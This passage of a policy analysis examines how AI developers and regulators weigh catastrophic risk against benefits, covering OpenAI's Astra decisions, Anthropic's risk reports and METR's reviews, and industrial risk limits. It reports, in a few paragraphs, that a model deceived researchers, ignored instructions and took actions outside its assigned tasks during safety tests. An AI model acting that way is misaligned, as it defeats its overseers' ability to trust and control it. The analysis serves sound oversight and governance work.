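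New York's legislature came closer to setting a real limit in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Courts might have considered a model's benefits when applying this standard, because American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing it with the usefulness of the activity. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and based most of the bill on California's text. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

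The EU's rules are the strictest of the three on paper. The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the Code, they should go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they have to act, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, that shows what compliance could look like.

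The Code lets each developer decide what "acceptable" risk means, but the developer must define measurable levels of risk, allow a safety margin and justify its choices. The Code doesn't specify how benefits should count in that judgement. A developer could try to justify a higher level of risk by pointing to larger benefits, but it would have to put the argument in writing for the EU's AI Office.

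European rules have also led OpenAI to cover harmful manipulation, which its entry criteria had excluded. The Code names manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers all four. However, OpenAI still describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has set risk levels only for the other three. It thinks monitoring for manipulation after release is likely to work better than testing beforehand.

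### How firm the limits are

The words "acceptable" and "sufficiently" could describe almost any level of danger. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, but said the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work.

Meta gives illustrative numbers. Before releasing a model above the moderate level, it might require safe responses to at least 80% of questions in a biological weapons test, and to at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get round the safeguards. At 40%, someone who tried three times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer, if each try were independent. One unsafe answer is far from enough to make a weapon, and Meta may set stricter requirements for more capable models. But refusal rates don't measure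 the probability of catastrophe, so a board couldn't compare them with the 1 in 3,600 at which the example release stops being worthwhile.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

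Risk tolerance was one of the weakest areas. Nearly every company failed to quantify how much risk it would accept. Most also failed to specify when they would pause development, or to look systematically for unidentified risks. Meta and Google have since replaced the versions of their policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, but neither new version sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

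These scores measure what companies have written, not what they do. A company with a vague policy and cautious managers may be safer than one with a precise policy that its managers ignore. Still, a written limit lets outsiders tell when a company has broken it.

The companies have several arguments for flexibility. Google says that its framework is based on "early and evolving research" and that its assessments will often be partly subjective. A precise limit might give false confidence if nobody can measure whether a model meets it. Google also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", and points out that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, which introduced its 2025 framework, argued that openly released models promote competition and help the United States stay ahead.

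A strict limit can block a worthwhile release. Suppose the company in the example adopted an acceptance limit (a level of risk it must not exceed, whatever the expected benefit) of 1 in 20,000 for the attack. It estimates the risk at 1 in 10,000, so it couldn't release the model, and the world would forgo $1.8 billion a year on average. But if staff allow for a 5% chance that their analysis is badly wrong, as in the earlier example, the release has an expected value of −$3.15 billion, and the limit prevents a loss. A strict limit is therefore most useful when a company's estimates tend to be too optimistic.

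The scientific arguments are good reasons to revise limits as tests improve, but they don't show that a company should exceed its current limit for an especially profitable or useful model. If anything, uncertain tests are a reason for a wider safety margin. The argument about innovation supports some weighing of benefits, but a company can weigh them openly when it sets the limit, before it has a finished model and a launch date.

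### Two tests of OpenAI's policy

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its policy to models it wanted to sell. On 7 August it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to this finding and to a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

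For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold, moved risky work into more isolated computer systems and expanded its monitoring. The monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

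The pause was a real sacrifice, but not a complete halt. Some Astra training and testing already met the stricter security requirements and continued, while many other tasks stayed paused. OpenAI's rule was to stop until it had specified good enough safeguards, so whether it complied depends on whether the new requirements counted as those safeguards. The company had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in August it was still planning the revision.

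On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and set out stronger safeguards for its release. The model went on sale that month, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In practice, the Critical rating required OpenAI to do more work before the release but did not prevent it.

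OpenAI had planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company said the model had fallen short on safety. In tests, it had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions outside its assigned tasks.

The model's expected benefits were considerable. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), it would have handled more complex tasks in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex with less human help. Working longer without supervision makes a model more useful if it stays within its instructions, but also increases the danger if it doesn't. A register with separate entries for productivity and loss of control could easily leave out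 this connection.

The decision shows that a failed safety test can stop a valuable release, even without a numerical limit on catastrophic risk. It is less clear that OpenAI was applying a limit on catastrophes in particular. Its Preparedness Framework treats a low level of deception as possible evidence that a model is safe, and deception is more worrying in the successor to a model that can break into well-protected systems. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because a model that lies and ignores instructions is a bad product.

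OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so stopping meant giving up only an improvement. A company that had fallen behind its rivals and had nothing else to sell would face much more pressure to decide that its safeguards were sufficient.

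## How Anthropic weighs catastrophic risk against benefits

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to promise to keep catastrophic risk below an acceptable level. Since February 2026, it has instead promised to publish an assessment of the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. This explanation, which Anthropic calls a risk-benefit determination, is the clearest published case of an AI developer weighing benefits against catastrophic risk. Anthropic's policy doesn't call for a risk matrix or a total score, so if a determination still overlooks a possible catastrophe, the cause must be something else.

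### The limit Anthropic had in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a threshold policy, like those of OpenAI and Meta. It described the company's original 2023 policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". For instance, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, against misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

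The policy said that if the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it found none, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. The company had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise.

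Benefits played a part in this policy too, mostly when Anthropic set the standards. It said that it had "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development" at that stage. After that, a model's usefulness couldn't excuse missing safeguards, but if several interim measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. The policy's weakness was that it never gave a number for "acceptable".

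Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

### The collective action argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a different reason for the change. The danger to society depends on what all AI developers do, but the old policy limited the risk from Anthropic's models whatever its competitors did. If one careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic called this a collective action problem and said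 that the situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

This argument can be right, as the example register shows. Suppose the company withdraws its model, and its customers, including any would-be attackers, move to a rival with weaker safeguards. The withdrawal removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack through the company's model but raises the chance of one through the rival's by 2 in 10,000, so the world's expected loss from attacks rises by $1 billion a year.

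But developers can use the same reasoning to excuse too much risk. Suppose ten developers sell equally dangerous models and an attacker needs only one of them. The chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year whether nine or ten models are on sale. Each developer can then truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, because stopping alone wouldn't make an attack less likely. Yet the ten together impose an expected loss of $10 billion a year. A developer that counts only its marginal risk should also count only its marginal benefits, since customers can switch to another model as easily as attackers can.

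Under version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its own plans still include some fixed minimums. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons, with no exception for especially useful models.

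Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, also has two promises to delay that depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
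- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that motivates the policy. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. A model also counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that could help design a new pathogen but couldn't automate AI research would trigger neither promise.

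### The steps in a Risk Report

Anthropic makes its risk-benefit determinations in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4, each report goes through roughly these steps:

1. Anthropic explains how it chose the threats and describes them.
2. For each threat, it presents its evidence about the models and their safeguards, then assesses the residual risk. It has to do this in absolute terms, without a discount for the risk that other developers impose.
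3. It assesses the overall risk.
4. It explains "whether, and if so why" it believes that the benefits justify the risks.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's directors.

Anthropic's reports must meet additional requirements if it finds that models like its own pose a high risk across the industry and it defends going ahead partly by arguing that its marginal risk is small. It must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its judgement. It must also describe the benefits of keeping its models or building more advanced ones, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision,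 the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

These requirements guard against careless appeals to marginal risk. Anthropic has to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small, so it can't report a high risk as low by subtracting everyone else's share. But the policy doesn't specify a level of risk that no benefit could justify, or a method for comparing risks with benefits, so Anthropic could follow every step and still approve almost any risk, as long as it explained why.

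### The first determination

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February was the first under the new policy. It runs to about 100 pages, most of them about the threats. The section on benefits takes up about four pages and the determination itself only two sentences. Anthropic gave each threat its own rating:

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages a powerful organisation in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
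| AI automates research, which could upset the balance of power or speed up dangerous AI | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced teams make new types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Listing threats this way avoids some of the problems of a matrix. Anthropic deals with fraud and privacy breaches under other policies, so they don't draw attention away from catastrophes. The list also has no severity ceiling, and the report describes weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19.

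Anthropic chose the threats partly by expected damages, which it defines as the sum of each harm's probability times its size. It sometimes makes rough estimates and sometimes reasons informally. In one of its illustrations, sabotage by an AI model does no immediate damage but makes a global catastrophe 50% more likely, so its expected harm is about half that of the catastrophe itself. In the example register, sabotage that raised the attack's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000 would have an expected cost of $500 million, even if nobody noticed it at the time.

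Another of Anthropic's criteria could lead it to omit a threat. Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. It has such reasons for biological weapons, but it might give lower priority to an unprecedented kind of catastrophe with no obvious link to AI's abilities.

The benefits in the report are mostly different from those in the example register. Anthropic concentrates on what it can achieve beyond the rest of the industry by having some of the world's most capable models, and it describes three kinds of benefit:

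- extra effort on especially useful applications, such as medical research and education
- methods for making AI safer that other developers can copy
- better information for governments and the public about what AI can do

This is the right comparison for a company that also relies on marginal risk. The second and third kinds could reduce the risk of catastrophe, so they may belong in the risk assessment, as faster vaccine development does.

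The report gives a few figures on benefits, including discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and more than 10,000 scientists who had used certain research tools in the previous 28 days. It doesn't estimate what these benefits are worth or how far Anthropic's safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic (2026) has since listed more benefits in a separate Public Benefit Report, including more than 33,000 serious software flaws that security teams found with Claude and a World Health Organization Ebola outbreak report that now takes under an hour instead of up to a day. A board could not use any of these figures to work out how large a chance of a pandemic the benefits would justify.

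In the determination, Anthropic says that the risks are low for each threat and that its work to date would "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Its reason is that this work keeps the company in a position to do several potentially beneficial things. So the determination is mainly a case for having Anthropic at the frontier of AI, and only indirectly for any particular model. If the company could delay a model for three months to improve its safeguards and still be at the frontier, the benefits of being there wouldn't justify releasing it immediately.

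The determination also moves rather quickly from the risk of each threat to the risk of all of them together, though four separate low risks can add up to a larger one. If each threat were as unlikely and as damaging as the attack in the example register, the chance of at least one occurring in a year would be about 1 in 2,500. The expected loss would be $4 billion, more than the register's expected gains of $3.3 billion.

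The report does not rate one possible harm, which it calls a "difficult-to-analyze caveat". By building powerful models, Anthropic may speed up other developers, who can learn from its work or attract more investment because of its success. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but Anthropic argues that it could also reduce risk, for example by keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian governments. It is unknown whether the net effect is harmful or beneficial, and it could conceivably be larger than the effects the report does rate.

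Pairing risks with benefits doesn't hide a catastrophe in the February report, because the four threats and their ratings would be the same without the pages on benefits. Readers see all four threats, which is much better than seeing only a net total of +$1.8 billion. Anthropic could still judge that the benefits outweigh a catastrophe without measuring either, but the benefits mattered little in February because it had already rated every risk as low. It wrote that the section on benefits might become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose.

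### How low is "low"?

Anthropic says on its policy page that Risk Reports "quantify risk". But the conclusions in the February summary are given in words, not numbers, and a word such as "low" can cover a wide range of probabilities. In the example register, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance might both be called low, but the release is worthwhile only if the chance is 1 in 10,000.

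The range gets wider when an argument has several steps. In its second report, published in August, Anthropic divided its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, into eight main claims. Three of the claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August are roughly these:

- Models are "unlikely" to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has detected, is "very unlikely".
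- Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would happen only if all three claims were wrong, and that the claims are independent. One reader might take "unlikely" to mean 5%, "very unlikely" to mean 1%, and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards fail 30% of the time. Another might choose 20%, 5% and 45%.

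0.05 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0045, or about 1 in 220

Both are reasonable readings of the same words, but the second probability is 30 times the first. If the damage were $10 trillion, the example release would break even at a probability of about 1 in 3,600, so it would be worthwhile under the first reading but not the second.

Still, dividing the argument into claims has a clear advantage over giving a bare rating, because critics can see which claim they disagree with. Numbers wouldn't remove the uncertainty either, but with a range such as "between 1 in 200 and 1 in 7,000", readers could at least see that the answer to the cost-benefit question depends on where in the range the true figure is.

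### What changed by August

The August report covers the period up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post of the same name on the report's security content, reports that two of the four threats, misalignment and known types of chemical and biological weapon, moved up, though neither went above "low".

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" after models misbehaved during hacking tests. Anthropic said that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating and that it made the change to reflect uncertainty. This fits Ord and colleagues' advice to allow for the chance that a reassuring argument is wrong.

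The change to the weapons rating followed a mistake. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and had around 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would have alerted reviewers.

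When Anthropic discovered this, it used one of its models to search the conversations. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, but says that finding it makes other unknown gaps more likely.

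Anthropic later raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" because the February report hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The benefits had nothing to do with the change. The corrected rating wouldn't have changed the February determination, which had already described every risk as "low". This suggests that the weighing isn't very sensitive to the ratings that go into it, at least at this end of the scale.

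Anthropic also changed two of its thresholds between the reports. In February, a model met the threshold for new types of weapon if it could "significantly help" threat actors. Since May, it has had to be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team would no longer need one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may significantly help the relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold.

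That looks like moving a limit as models approach it, though one part of the threshold became stricter. The February version applied only to weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19, while version 3.4 includes weapons that could do about as much. Anthropic says the new wording matches the danger better. The change matters less than it would have in 2025, because crossing this threshold no longer stops a release.

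The other change concerns the automation of AI research. Under version 3.4, a model can cross this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI training normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold. It doesn't count if AI tools make progress much faster than it would have been without them but the overall pace is still steady or slowing. Anthropic wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, which it admits has been difficult to define.

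Before publishing, Anthropic asked Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, to review the draft on misalignment and gave the model access to internal messages and documents. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A model's review is poor evidence that the model is trustworthy, but people with access to the same records can check its specific criticisms.

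### METR's reviews

The nonprofit METR has reviewed parts of both reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to show how capable its newest models were. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the rating therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and concluded that the risk from automating any kind of research was very low. The opinions of 16 well-informed people are some evidence, but they are weak support for a judgement about catastrophe.

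Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

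If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, the rating will go out of date as they improve. The benefits would then have to justify a larger risk, and the company might not know how much larger.

By November METR had much better access, including a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this threat. On the day the review came out, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI twice as quickly as in the previous year. The policy's test also depends on whether AI caused the acceleration and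 whether it will continue.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, said that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That reason follows from the collective action argument, since a faster competitor with weaker safeguards would increase the danger to everyone. The redaction also protects Anthropic's business. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

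In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) argues that the problem goes beyond redactions, because companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If so, outside reviewers can judge whether Anthropic's reasoning is sensible, but they can't confirm a rating of "low" the way an accountant confirms a figure.

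### Whether flexibility is worth the lost promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI, was at first sceptical of the Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August report, he said he had been wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept to itself. He called the report a "moderately positive update overall", provided the company wasn't leaving out the worst of it. Such disclosure is an advantage of the new policy for someone worried about hidden catastrophes, since the old policy didn't require a regular public account of the total risk.

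The policy analyst Nathan Calvin has criticised version 3 of Anthropic's policy, partly because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risk (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He is right that the policy no longer requires Anthropic to slow or stop in that case. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it is free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it always had that freedom.

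Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin and, in Mowshowitz's summary, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. More broadly, Amodei argues for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that it is possible to build AI responsibly. He says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for California's SB 53 and its strict biological safeguards. He said the safeguards had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons.

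Anthropic's policy relies heavily on this argument. Being at the frontier is the main benefit in the February determination, and the fear of losing that position is the main reason for giving up the fixed limit. If Amodei is wrong about how much a leading company influences its competitors, both the benefit and the reason are weaker. SB 53 is some evidence for his view, although it sets no limit on risk.

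There is also some evidence that Anthropic will slow down without a fixed limit requiring it to. Cotra noted in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. OpenAI's policy required a halt, while Anthropic's left the decision largely to its own judgement. But both companies slowed at about the same time, so neither fell behind the other, whereas Anthropic adopted its new policy for the case in which it would have to slow down alone.

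## Ways of keeping catastrophic risks visible, and their costs

In its old policy, Anthropic promised to keep risk below an acceptable level but never gave that level a number. Suppose the company in the example sets one and won't release a model with more than a 1 in a million chance per year of causing a loss above $1 trillion. Staff check this acceptance limit first and weigh the benefits only if the model passes.

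The attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, 100 times the limit, so the model fails. It would fail even if its expected gains were $3.3 trillion instead of $3.3 billion. Anyone who wants to release the model must first address the risk of the attack, which ranked last in the company's matrix.

If staff find safeguards that make the attack 100 times less likely, its expected loss falls from $1 billion to $10 million and the register's total rises to +$2.79 billion. Netting then does little harm, because the total no longer includes a large chance of catastrophe. The safeguards are a net benefit to the world if they cost less than $990 million a year. But if no such safeguards exist, the company has to give up a release worth $1.8 billion a year by its own estimates.

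### Limits in other industries

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts industrial risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE regards a risk in the top region as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits", and rules the activity out unless the operator can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. People will tolerate a risk in the middle region for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Risks in the bottom region are so small that HSE doesn't usually ask for more safeguards.

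Under ALARP, an operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A safeguard that halves the chance of the attack saves $500 million on average. If it cost $600 million, ordinary analysis would reject it, but ALARP would probably require it. Critics call the rule vague and say it can stifle innovation, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which studies how AI developers could use the kinds of limits found in other industries.

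HSE has separate limits for individuals and for large accidents. A member of the public shouldn't face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year from an industrial activity, and HSE considers 1 in a million broadly acceptable. For a single major industrial site, HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this figure on the risk from a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements.

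Some regulators lower the allowed probability of an event as the number of deaths it would cause rises. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear rule that allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of ten deaths. When the number of deaths rises by some factor, the allowed chance falls by the square of that factor, so the limit for 100 deaths is 1 in 10 million. The table applies these rules to the attack, assuming, as before, that it would kill a million people.

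| Limit | Highest acceptable chance per year | Result for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, death of any one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Passes easily, at 1 in 80 million |
| HSE, 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | Passes |
| HSE, tightened in proportion to deaths | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times over |
| Dutch nuclear rule | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 100 billion times over |
| The company's limit | 1 in a million | 100 times over |

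The individual limit misses the attack because the risk is spread across 8 billion people. The 50-death limit misses it because, like a matrix, it has an open-ended top band of "50 or more", so a million deaths count the same as 50. HSE says its figure applies directly only to major industrial sites and can be extended to other numbers of deaths, but a company that copied the figure without extending it would conclude that the attack was tolerable. The Dutch rule is too strict to use, since nobody could show that any activity meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 trillion.

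In practice, the British limits are less strict than they sound. HSE says the individual limits "rarely bite". The limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, while about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work in 1999/2000. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites, says that current policy is not to enforce reductions in risks that are "purely societally based", meaning risks that matter only because of the total number of possible deaths. However, legal guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says that the possibility of many people dying at once should affect what counts as a grossly disproportionate cost.

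### Limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues think AI developers should set limits on the probability and severity of harm, but should not yet base decisions on those limits alone. They recommend using the limits mainly to set capability thresholds, which most large developers already have, because tests of what a model can do are much more reliable than estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Staff would describe how a model could lead to an attack, estimate how capable it would have to be before the risk exceeded the limit, and require extra safeguards at that point.

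In Koessler and colleagues' scheme, benefits should influence where the limit is set. In the example, the release breaks even at a 1 in 3,600 chance of the attack. If the company added a tenfold safety margin, its limit would be 1 in 36,000. This is far looser than 1 in a million, but the chance of the attack is still 3.6 times the limit. Once the limit is in use, a larger gain from one model wouldn't change it. The one exception they allow is that a company might keep a capability threshold that seems too lenient because the capability is very useful.

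The effect of a limit depends on which risks are added together and over what period, as well as on the number. If the company's limit applied to each register entry separately, staff could split the attack into 100 variants, each with a chance of 1 in a million, and every one would pass. American regulators of rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, but replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An attacker might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so a limit on harm within 12 months of release could miss the attack.

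In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) rely more heavily on the limit, which they call a risk tolerance. They would translate it into two things staff can measure, how capable the model is and how well its safeguards work. Any two of the limit, the capability and the safeguards determine the third.

Suppose the model's test results imply a 1 in 10,000 chance of the attack before the company adds more safeguards. To meet a limit of 1 in a million, the new safeguards have to stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A more capable model with a 1 in 1,000 chance would need safeguards that stop 99.9%. If the best available safeguards stop only 90%, the company can't release any model whose risk without them is above 1 in 100,000. Campos and colleagues would also pause development until the safeguards were good enough. They think few safeguards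 exist against the most serious risks, so developers would mostly have to meet the limit by restricting their models' capabilities.

It is hard to work out what probability of harm a test result implies. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts. In one of their examples, experts would identify the hacking task a model must be able to do before it makes a criminal group 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. That seems feasible for hacking, which happens constantly, but experts on pandemic-scale attacks would have almost no cases to draw on.

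Later work has developed the idea but has not produced an agreed number. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, offered principles and case studies for companies and governments. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that researchers have built nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. But they found that developers often leave out the safety margins that European rules call for, and that nobody has settled whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI.

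### Curves that keep the gains in

A company that doesn't want a fixed limit can still show its board the loss curve that Kaplan and Garrick recommended. To draw it, staff list every combination of events and work out the probability and total loss for each. Then, for each size of loss, they add up the probabilities of all combinations that would lose at least that much. HSE uses the same method with deaths instead of money.

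The earlier curve for the example register left out opportunities. To include them, staff can subtract each year's gains from that year's losses and plot the result.

| Loss in a year | Threats only | After subtracting that year's gains |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion or more | 84% | 5.9% |
| $1 billion or more | 16% | 1.1% |
| About $10 trillion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The gains make ordinary losses much rarer, because they usually cover the cost of fraud and a privacy breach. But they barely change the last row, because they can offset at most $7 billion of the $10 trillion. So a curve, unlike a single total, can include opportunities without hiding the attack.

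The board can also draw an acceptance limit on the same chart. The company's limit would be a line at 1 in a million for losses above $1 trillion. The release fails because its curve is 100 times higher than the line.

The curve needs logarithmic scales on both axes, and directors need to know how to read them. On a chart 20 centimetres tall with evenly spaced percentages from 0 to 100%, a 0.01% chance is only 0.02 millimetres above the bottom, less than the thickness of the printed line. A single curve also hides disagreement between experts, which is why Kaplan and Garrick wanted several.

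According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice allows developers to report risks as a probability distribution, a score, or a matrix with entries such as "unlikely" and "high". A developer could therefore use the format that ranked the attack last.

### Measuring the worst 1% of years

Boards that want a single number can use one that describes only the tail. Banks use two such measures, value at risk and expected shortfall. At the 99% level, value at risk is the smallest amount that losses have at most a 1% chance of exceeding, and expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

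Without the attack, the worst possible year in the example register has both fraud and a privacy breach, which together cost $1 billion. The chance of this is 16%, so every year in the worst 1% has a loss of $1 billion. Value at risk and expected shortfall are therefore both $1 billion.

Adding the attack doesn't change the value at risk. Losses are above $1 billion in only 0.01% of years, so there is still a better than 99% chance that they won't exceed that amount. Expected shortfall changes a great deal, because the worst 1% of years now consists of 0.01% with a loss of $10 trillion and 0.99% with a loss of $1 billion:

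(0.0001 × $10,000 billion + 0.0099 × $1 billion) ÷ 0.01 ≈ $101 billion

Both results barely change if staff first subtract each year's gains, so expected shortfall reveals the attack even in a register that includes opportunities.

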